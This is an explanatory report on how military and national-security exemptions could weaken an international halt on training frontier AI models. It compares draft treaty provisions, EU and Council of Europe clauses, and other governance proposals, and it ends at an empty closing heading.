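# Military and national-security exemptions from a halt on frontier AI training

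## What a halt would forbid and what a military exemption would leave running

A halt on training frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, would be a binding international agreement that forbids training models above a set size or capability. A military exemption is any rule that lets a defence or intelligence programme do what the halt forbids everyone else to do, or avoid the checks that everyone else accepts. How much a halt would achieve depends a good deal on how wide the exemption is, since a ministry that may keep training can in principle carry on the work that companies have had to stop.

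No halt is in force as of December 2026. In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but the endorsement is not binding. The safety standards that President Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed later that month are voluntary (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The United States and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which commits them only to talks. In November Trump told Pacific leaders that his government opposed global rules that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). On 30 November Britain's prime minister was still appealing for an international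 agreement to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have gone further than governments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, article by article. MIRI holds that AI far smarter than humans, built with present methods, would probably end in catastrophe. The draft is useful even to readers who disagree, because it turns vague ideas about a halt into definitions that a lawyer could argue over.

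### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of these numbers or more. Training is the automated process that adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs, so engineers do not write them by hand.

Developers train AI models in two stages. In pre-training, they start with a blank model and train it on very large datasets until its parameters capture general patterns. In post-training, they adjust the model for particular purposes, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Using the trained model, which engineers call inference, does not change its parameters, however elaborate the instructions.

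The halt that Scher and colleagues propose depends on the difference between training a model and using one. They define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting. Large training runs would stop, but people could keep using existing models. Further training of models that predate the agreement is harder to deal with. Developers have openly released the weights of many such models, so nobody could realistically stop others from running them. The draft counts any training of an old model as post-training and sets a tighter limit on it than on training a new model. Without that limit, a laboratory could train an old model so heavily that it became, in effect, a new one.

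### Why the limit falls on computation

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to forbid dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate beforehand how much computation a training run will use, and an inspector can check it. Computation also tracks capability well enough to serve as a stand-in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, treats total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them.

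Four measures come up constantly in proposals of this sort.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) by 2025, and GPT-4 was the earliest.

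An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of hardware speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed, which is realistic, perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, while a single one would need more than three centuries.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that achieves the same capability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so what took 9 × 10²⁴ operations last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year. Progress is uneven, and by the same estimate the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

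*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If algorithmic progress triples efficiency each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years after the base year is equivalent to one of 9 × 10²⁴ operations using the base year's methods.

These last two measures expose a weakness in any halt that limits only compute. Finke (2026) states in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a limit would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained beneath it. That is why the MIRI draft also restricts research on training methods. A military exemption that let a defence laboratory look for better training methods could weaken a halt even if the laboratory never ran a large model, since anyone who learned the methods would need less compute to reach the same capability.

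### Using, training and cheating

Suppose a state has joined a halt that uses the MIRI draft's limits of 10²⁴ operations for training a new model and 10²³ for further training of an old one. Its defence ministry has a model from before the agreement, which analysts use to summarise intercepted messages. The ministry's engineers then fine-tune the model on the ministry's archives, using 5 × 10²² operations. Next, they plan to train a larger model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit.

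The analysts are using an existing model, so the halt does not affect them. Much of the diplomacy about military AI concerns only this kind of use. After the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an understanding restricts what commanders do with a model, but a state could fully comply with it and still train models as large as it liked. Similarly, armies could use existing models for any task they chose without violating a halt on training.

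Using a model can contribute to training new ones if the model is strong enough to do AI research, and this overlap is becoming more important. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, and they warned that checking what people do with a model is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. By November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office in London was describing a time, perhaps soon, when AI development might involve little or no human work. If that is right, a ministry that is free to use a strong old model can have it do AI research that a compute limit would not count.

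The fine-tuning counts as training, but it stays under the limit, so it is permitted. A hospital or a car maker could do the same. The ministry may still want an exemption, because permitted runs are subject to checks. For a run of this size, Scher and colleagues would require the state to report all the training code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. Their draft includes safeguards against copying and disclosure, and expressly anticipates classified data. But it is hard to picture an intelligence service opening its archives to a rival's officials under any safeguards. So the demand for exemptions may well start with small projects that the halt already permits.

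Only the larger model breaks the general limit. If a rule allows the ministry to train it, the project is an exempt programme. If no rule does and the ministry trains it anyway in a hidden building, the project is a covert violation, which Scher and colleagues count among the chief threats to their agreement. An exempt programme may be as highly classified as an illegal one. The difference between them is legal, and outsiders will have trouble seeing it. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is what the ministry would need for its twelve-day run. But locating the building does not reveal what the chips inside are computing, and if the agreement allows some military training, the state can offer an innocent explanation for what would otherwise look like evidence of cheating.

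### Five ways military training can continue

The simplest way to exempt the military is to leave defence outside the agreement's scope, which takes one sentence to the effect that nothing in the agreement applies to activities for national defence. The ministry can then train its 5 × 10²⁴ model, or one a hundred times larger, without invoking an exception, asking permission or reporting to anybody. The remaining questions are what "national defence" means and whether a company working under contract falls within it.

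A licence is much narrower than an exemption, because the ban covers everyone and an authority may approve only particular runs above the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives this power to its international technical body. It names civilian or protective purposes (safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology), but the list ends with "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", which could cover a military project. The United States and China would each hold a veto over the body's decisions, so a defence ministry in either country would have to describe its plans to its main rival and hope the rival did not object. That might work for a model that defends hospital and power networks along with military ones, but it is hard to see it working for a weapons project.

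Lighter inspection keeps the prohibition intact but reduces what others can see. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would adapt its checks to how sensitive a site is for national security. At more sensitive sites, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on automated instruments. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres at all, and that milder checks would make the agreement easier to accept. They add that somebody would still have to verify that no dangerous training goes on there. The ministry's large model would therefore stay illegal, but others would be less likely to notice it. If the checks became thin enough, the practical result would be close to a scope exclusion that nobody voted for.

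A state can also suspend its participation or leave. Several arms-control treaties allow a party to withdraw when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. Finke recalls that Russia announced it was suspending New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, citing alleged American non-compliance.

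A state that withdraws from the halt is no longer bound by it, which for its military programme has the same effect as an exemption. How useful withdrawal is depends on the notice period and what happens during it. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that a signatory that sees an outside state building one has time to leave the limit and stay ahead. The MIRI draft requires twelve months. MIRI explains that during that year the other parties may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the departing state must cooperate. A military programme could therefore start training after four months under Finke's clause, but under MIRI's it would wait a year and might have no chips left to train on.

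Finally, the text may not mention defence, and states may interpret the omission in their own favour. Whether they can do so depends largely on whom the prohibition binds. If it forbids "developers" or "companies" to train above the limit, the ministry's lawyers can argue that a government laboratory is neither. Scher and colleagues leave less room for this argument, since their draft has each state promise not to conduct such runs itself or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. Looser wording is easier to negotiate, and a government that wants to keep the option of conducting such a run has a reason to prefer it. The other parties may not learn of that government's interpretation until it acts on it, and a run like the ministry's takes less than two weeks.

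## How existing AI laws and agreements leave out defence and intelligence

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence both contain clauses that exclude defence and intelligence. The Act mainly regulates AI products on their way to the market, and the Convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither forbids anyone to train a large model. But diplomats who had to draft a halt quickly would probably borrow wording that governments had accepted before, and small differences in that wording would decide whether a defence ministry could keep training.

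### The AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 2*, leaves member states' competences in national security unaffected, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the task. It also excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion extends to systems that stay outside the EU but whose output is used inside it only for those purposes.

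The word "exclusively" tightly limits the exclusion for sellers but hardly limits it for armies. A company that offers the same image-recognition system to an army and a supermarket chain has to comply with the Act. The army's own use of the system is outside the Act, because the exclusion applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, so one product can fall under two legal regimes. The opening of the clause's explanatory paragraph, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, omits the word "exclusively". Later, the recital confirms that a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when an army takes it up, with or without changes. Recitals guide interpretation and do not bind, but here the recital and the article support the same reading.

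The Act also does not define a military purpose. While it was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) noted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that the EU treaties refer to military assets, means and capabilities but never to military purposes. ECNL asked whether an army has a military purpose when it uses biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. It considered national security even harder to define, citing Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group nominally built for national security but that police forces allegedly used too. ECNL concluded that no one can identify in advance a technology that serves only national security.

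That objection is stronger for a frontier model than for spyware. A model trained on much of the public internet can both summarise intercepted messages and write advertising copy, and nothing in its weights makes it military. Its purpose can be exclusively military only in the sense that a ministry promises to keep the model to itself.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" extends the exclusion beyond the state. According to the recital, it makes no difference whether the body is public or private. ECNL had complained that the drafts left one case unclear, that of a private firm which develops a military system on its own initiative, with no government order, and then offers it to armies. The final wording seems to settle the case in the firm's favour, since the test is what the system is for and the firm's status is irrelevant. (Some American state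 laws on AI take a different route and exempt work done under certain federal contracts.)

A military system may also be put to other uses later. In its 2021 revision of the draft, the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed that a system developed exclusively for military purposes should come under the Act if somebody used it for anything else. The final recital keeps this rule and applies it even to temporary use, for instance in law enforcement or humanitarian work. Whoever puts the system to the new use must then make it comply. This is sensible for a product law, because an owner can still add documentation, testing and human oversight to a finished system. A ban on training has no such remedy, because the model has already been trained.

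### Systems and models

Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems", but the Act's rules for the most capable AI apply to "general-purpose AI models", which it defines separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system consists of a model and the further components needed to operate it. Duties on a model therefore fall on its developer, while duties on a system can fall on whoever builds it into a product or uses it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

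Read literally, the EU AI Act's military exclusion covers AI systems but not AI models. Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which exclude scientific research and pre-release development respectively, support that reading. Both refer to "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters could have named models in the military exclusion too. A company that trained a very large model only for a defence ministry could in theory be exempt from the rules on systems but still have to comply with those on models.

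A government could reasonably reply that the sentence about competences in national security limits the whole Act, including the chapter on models. It could also reply that the duties on models apply mainly when a developer places a model on the market, which a ministry that trains one for its own analysts never does. The gap therefore probably matters little in practice, except for a contractor that sells the same model to civilian customers, and those sales make it subject to the duties anyway.

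Judges decide how far the competence sentence reaches. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the surveillance of communications, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state does not escape EU law merely because it has acted to protect national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the Act fits badly with this case law, and that the difficulty of separating national security from public security, which the Act does cover, adds to the uncertainty. Parties to a halt might not have a court that can reject their national-security claims, as EU members do, and some trade agreements let the state invoking the exception judge whether it applies.

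### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. According to Schwab and colleagues, it is the only binding international treaty on AI. Article 3 contains three exclusions, and the differences between them are easy to miss.

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the Convention to activities in the lifecycle of AI systems that relate to protecting its national security interests. A state may still choose to hold its intelligence services to the treaty. Exempt activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and must respect the state's democratic institutions and processes.

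Article 3(4) places matters relating to national defence outside the Convention. The exclusion has no conditions, and a state does not have to invoke it. Its wording closely follows the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work altogether. The broadest exclusion in the first AI treaty was therefore inherited from the organisation's existing rules and has little to do with AI. A halt negotiated inside an existing organisation could acquire an exemption in the same way, without anybody having argued for it.

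Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption does not mention defence or intelligence, and it applies equally to universities, companies and ministries.

The Convention's exclusions are wider than the AI Act's. An activity need only "relate" to national security or defence to be excluded, whereas the Act requires an exclusive purpose. The exclusion in Article 3(2) of the Convention also plainly covers training, because it applies to a system's lifecycle, which includes development. Article 2(3) of the Act refers only to marketing, putting into service and use.

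### How common the exclusions are

Nobody has counted the AI rules that exempt defence and national security. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in nineteen countries and the European Union up to 30 July 2026 and report that carve-outs comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but they give no number. They deliberately left defence and national security out of their dataset. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether none exists or it is secret, so any total would be too low by an unknown amount.

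The sample also covers only "middle powers", which the study defines as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It therefore excludes the United States and China, the two states whose military programmes would matter most under a halt.

Even a full count of these exclusions would need careful interpretation, because exempting the army from a weak rule changes little for anyone else. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on a model's developer to have it evaluated. The recurrence of these clauses is good evidence that governments expect them, but it does little to show that they would be harmless in a treaty that consists entirely of a prohibition.

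The study also found that most jurisdictions do not separate models from systems. Of 52 legal definitions of general-purpose AI or a similar term, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. Eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. If a halt left national law to define its terms, the same defence exclusion could cover training in one country and only deployment in another.

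### Political agreements

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Under the two-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team verify those controls, use an independent outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

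Mascellino's summary does not mention classified or defence work. A voluntary agreement needs an exclusion less than a law does, because a company can break a promise it finds inconvenient. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. The commitments also come from companies, so they would not cover a government laboratory that trained its own model. This omission would matter more if Congress turned the accord into law, which the signatories contemplate. A firm that trained a model for an intelligence agency would then need either an outside auditor with a security clearance or an exemption.

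In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on military AI. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration sets out principles for armed forces that deploy AI, such as keeping people responsible for what AI-powered weapons do, but it does not limit the size of the models that signatories can train.

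The understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping at Shenzhen in November also covers the use of military AI, not its development. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", Reuters reported, and every term in his account concerns decisions and operations. In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the understanding. He evidently saw no conflict between restraint in using military AI and a race to develop it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the restraint will work.

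### What the clauses would permit in a halt

Suppose the same ministry wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the negotiators have copied one of the European clauses word for word.

If a halt on training copied the AI Act's product exclusion, it would be unclear whether a defence ministry could still train a frontier model. The clause excludes systems marketed, put into service or used for military purposes. Training is none of these, and it produces a model rather than a system. A strict reader would conclude that the ministry's training run was still illegal and that the clause exempted only later use of the model, which a halt on training would not have forbidden anyway. The ministry's lawyers would reply that the negotiators must have intended the clause to have some effect. The lawyers would have a much easier case if the negotiators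 had instead copied the European Commission's first draft, which excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Under that version, the ministry could train its model, keep it in military hands for a year and then pass it to a state-owned company. The halt would apply to the company's use of the model but would have no rule for undoing the training.

The Act's sentence on competences would weaken a treaty more than it weakens the Act. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, so it makes sense to list a power they kept. In a treaty between sovereign states, every party starts with full power over its own security. A promise not to affect that power could exempt from the halt any project that a government described as a security matter, including one entrusted to a private laboratory.

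Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would allow a training run for intelligence analysis with little dispute, because training is part of an AI system's lifecycle and intelligence analysis relates to national security. The article's conditions would not help the other parties to a halt, since a ministry can respect human rights and democratic procedure while training a model a hundred times larger than the halt's limit.

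Article 3(4) would allow the run too, and would probably stop inspectors from looking at it. If the agreement excludes matters relating to national defence, it also excludes the ministry's chips, its data centres and any duty to declare them. A civilian intelligence agency might have to show that its work counted as defence, but a ministry of defence would not.

The research exclusions would weaken a halt more than the defence and intelligence exclusions. Article 3(3) of the Convention and Article 2(8) of the AI Act both leave out development work on AI that has not yet been released, which includes all training of new models. If either clause were copied into a halt, any laboratory, civilian or military, could train a model as large as it could afford, provided it did not release the result.

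## What proposals to halt frontier AI say about military programmes

Governments wrote the European military exclusions for rules that don't restrict AI training. A halt has to address AI training by militaries directly, but the most detailed draft agreement for one, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, has no defence clause. Several of its articles could still work like an exemption, depending on who holds votes and vetoes in the bodies that run the agreement.

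### The general rule in the MIRI draft

The draft sorts training runs into three bands by the number of operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must report the run beforehand and obtain approval. Below 10²², which sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach, anyone may train a model without telling anyone. A defence ministry, like a university, could therefore train a small model to sort sonar recordings without reporting it.

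A ministry that exceeded the limits could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose, because under Article II unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article XII lets other parties respond to credible evidence of such development, normally with sanctions first and, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure or military strikes on the hardware. An unauthorised military training run therefore has the same legal standing as an unauthorised run by a company and, in theory, carries the same risk of attack.

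The hardware rules do not exempt military owners either. Article V gives each state 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, which are sites the state has reported to the agreement's technical body. The state must also submit a register of the chips, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it likely that no large secret state-run AI facilities existed yet, and they expected that even classified programmes had bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. If they are right, a ministry would find it hard to keep an existing large cluster off the register, though this becomes less certain with each year that passes before an agreement.

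Article VIII's restrictions on research into training methods also bind the state's own laboratories. Research on specific applications is still allowed as long as it does not advance general capabilities. The draft's examples are peaceful, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, but its wording does not exclude military applications, so a defence laboratory could keep improving narrow tools such as sonar classifiers indefinitely.

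### Approval for medium-sized runs

The ministry's fine-tuning of its old model, at 5 × 10²² operations, falls in the middle band, so American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and either may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

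This gives Washington and Beijing a veto over each other's medium-sized military projects and over everybody else's. A French ministry would need the consent of both but could not block either one's projects. The two powers might routinely approve each other's runs, because each has projects of its own to protect, or they might both refuse, which would limit every defence ministry to models trained with fewer than 10²² operations.

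The draft also does not specify which of two rules governs a copy of an intelligence service's model that the technical body has collected during training. Under Article X, the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China, without filtering. Under Article XIII, states do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If Article X governs, the technical body could legally pass a British intelligence model to China.

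### Larger runs with permission

Article IV(4), which lets the technical body license particular runs, is the only provision in the draft that openly allows training above 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China can each veto a licence. They also appoint the Director-General, who must deem the activity safe, to a four-year term that they can jointly end early. No other state has a vote. The article sets no upper limit on the size of an authorised run and no expiry date for licences.

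A trade between the United States and China seems more likely to succeed than a request by either one alone. Each government could agree not to veto the other's project, so that the Pentagon could train a model for missile defence while the Chinese military trained one of its own. A cautious Director-General might refuse to call either project safe, but these are the only two governments that can end the Director-General's appointment. The training would not be secret, because the technical body oversees authorised runs above the limit and the other power receives what the body learns.

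Less conspicuous wording could have a similar effect. A state that discovers an illegal run on its territory must report it and stop it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. A ministry that had secretly done half of its training could therefore ask to finish. The Director-General may also change the compute limits immediately when inaction would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days before it needs approval from the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. The drafters were worried about sudden progress in AI, so they presumably meant this power for lowering the limits, but the text also allows raising them. In thirty days, 10,000 H100-equivalents at half their peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the 5 × 10²⁴ that the ministry wants for its larger model. A prompt American or Chinese veto should stop a misuse of this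 power, but it would be easy to close the gap by allowing emergency changes only downwards.

If the United States and China agreed with each other, they could exempt their militaries completely without using any of these provisions. They are initially the only members of the Executive Council, which can amend the agreement by consensus under Article XIV. Other states receive an explanation of a proposed amendment and can recommend amendments of their own, but they do not vote. The two powers could therefore adopt the exemption after every other state had submitted its chips to monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave open who else might join the council. A third member with a veto would make such an amendment harder to pass, but it would also be one more government able to protect its own sites.

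### Lighter monitoring of sensitive sites

Article VII(5) allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, which permit some secrecy but no extra training. At an ordinary declared facility, the technical body may use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, and it may rerun a sample of the declared work to verify the declarations. Scher and colleagues reasonably justify lighter checks at military sites on the ground that an army may own a large cluster for purposes unrelated to AI.

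If the technical body concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a site, the draft also requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. In principle, then, a ministry could not use Article VII(5) to negotiate token checks and keep running its chips.

The draft lets council members veto decisions about their own facilities, which might in practice exempt the US and Chinese militaries from inspection. China could veto lighter checks at a Pentagon data centre, and the United States could veto an order to switch that data centre off. The site would then remain subject to the full checks on paper while its operator refused to admit anyone, and the technical body could do nothing further on its own. An Indian or Russian military site would have no such protection unless its government had joined the council. Scher and colleagues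 acknowledge that unequal checks might damage the agreement if states came to see them as unfair, and letting some states block enforcement at their own sites would make the checks very unequal.

### Challenge inspections

Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the site of a suspected violation. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own military bases. After approval, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

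A government outside the council cannot vote against being inspected, but it can reject individual inspectors, because both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve them. A defence ministry could therefore stall by objecting to one inspector after another. The draft asks the technical body to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should shorten these disputes.

Training concealed by the consensus rule would still be unlawful, and the United States and China would each try to detect it with their own satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Scher and colleagues concede that it may not be feasible to gather intelligence on efforts inside a rival's military facilities, and they look to whistleblowers to provide some of the missing information. Article X protects officials and contractors as well as company employees. It cancels confidentiality agreements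 that would silence them and forbids criminal proceedings against them. This would be a major concession for a defence ministry, which would have to let an officer go unpunished for telling foreigners about a classified project.

The draft's whistleblower protection works best against covert violations. An engineer on an exempt programme would have no violation to report. The engineer could still use the draft's protection for people who reveal other activities that "pose a serious risk of human extinction", but would have to defend a judgment about extinction, whereas someone on an illegal project would only have to show that it exceeded a numerical limit.

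### The same treaty with votes in place of vetoes

A companion version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same compute limits and allows larger runs for nearly the same purposes, but its political arrangements are quite different. The Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties, and no member has a veto.

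A training run above 10²⁴ operations needs approval from a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if everyone takes part. China alone could not block an American military model, and the two powers could not approve each other's projects without the support of eight more governments. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to a Pentagon or Chinese army data centre over its owner's objection. These rules make an exemption much harder to obtain or hide, but the United States and China would also be less likely to sign them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own structure follows the existing distribution of power.

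The companion version protects military secrets better for medium-sized runs. The international agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. If it does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. A French or Japanese ministry would probably prefer this arrangement to one in which American and Chinese inspectors review its training data.

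### Proposals that name who may train

Some proposals allow only a particular institution to train AI above a set limit, so a defence ministry's position depends on whether it can take part in that institution. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on developing systems above an agreed amount of computation and a promise to avoid an AI arms race. States would later negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. Miotti and Wasil's policy paper *Taking Control* (2023) combines a global cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure and internationally governed laboratory that would continue research on advanced AI.

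The exemption applies to the consortium and does not extend to national defence ministries as such. But the consortium's members would own a laboratory whose models could be more capable than any outside it, and could be as useful for planning a war as for curing a disease. Governments would have to agree on who could use the models and for what. Officers who worked at the consortium might also take what they learned about training methods back to their own states, which would require no permission and would not be recorded in a chip register.

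Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes governing frontier AI development without stopping it. National regulators would supervise frontier training, an international agency would monitor the regulators, and an agreement on chips would keep advanced hardware from states that did not join. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the largest training runs. Under Belfield's plan, the partnership would absorb the remaining projects in phase four and reach agreements with adversaries only in phase five.

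Until the last phase, one alliance would hold the world's most capable models, and its rivals would have only its word that it was not putting them to military use. The Chinese government would have good reason to regard the partnership as a military programme, whatever its charter said. Letting the partnership continue under a halt would exempt only one side, which is much harder to negotiate than an exemption for both.

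*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold may continue if it passes rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. If these rules applied to a defence ministry, an institute from another country could order the ministry to stop. Outsiders would also audit the security of a classified network, and would almost certainly learn where it was weak.

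Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. This argument weighs against any exemption for secret military work. Restraint is mutual only if both countries' armed forces take part, and neither government could be confident of that if the other's defence laboratories were exempt from audits.

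### Rules for civilian AI only

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) limits its proposal to civilian AI. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries that regulate their companies to a common standard. Certified states could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips.

A civilian scope makes such a scheme easier to negotiate, since countries don't have to open military sites to inspectors, but it also exempts all military training. A country could in principle keep its certificate while its defence ministry trained a model a thousand times larger than any its companies were allowed to train. The certificate would help the ministry by keeping the country's supply of chips open. Trager and colleagues were designing regulation for an industry that would continue to grow, so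 the omission does less damage in their scheme than it would in a halt. If negotiators turned a civilian scheme into a halt by lowering the permitted size of a training run, every frontier developer would have a reason to look for a military customer.

### National pauses

A legislature could order a pause without waiting for a treaty. US Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development and threatened Senate action if they do not, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. A law modelled on his demand would bind companies but not the Pentagon's own laboratories.

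A pause bill might leave federal laboratories free to train even if it contains no defence exception. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a bill that forbade any person to train above a limit might not apply to those laboratories. To bind them, Congress would have to name federal agencies and say whether a company working for one of them counts as a company or as part of the government.

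The same article reports that Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of the Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis, has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear treaty forbids most of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons, but it recognises five states that already had them and sets no date for them to disarm. An AI treaty that copied it closely would let the countries with the strongest military programmes keep training.

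The table compares the designs by who could train above the limit, or at the frontier where a design sets no ban.

| Proposal | Who may train | Who approves | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Only projects with special permission | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Technical body, with the United States and China |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Only projects with special permission | Two-thirds of a fifteen-member council | International agency |
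| Miotti and Wasil, compute-cap treaty | Nobody | Nobody | An agency that states would negotiate later |
| Miotti and Wasil, *Taking Control* | Multinational consortium | The consortium's international governors | Member states, through the consortium |
| Belfield | Partnership of the United States, allies and companies | National regulators | International agency, which monitors the regulators |
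| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Any developer that passes oversight | Network of AI safety institutes, which can order a pause | Auditors under the network |
| Trager and colleagues | Civilian developers under national rules; military work falls outside | National regulators | International AI Organization, which certifies countries |

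## Why states ask for military exemptions and whether the reasons hold

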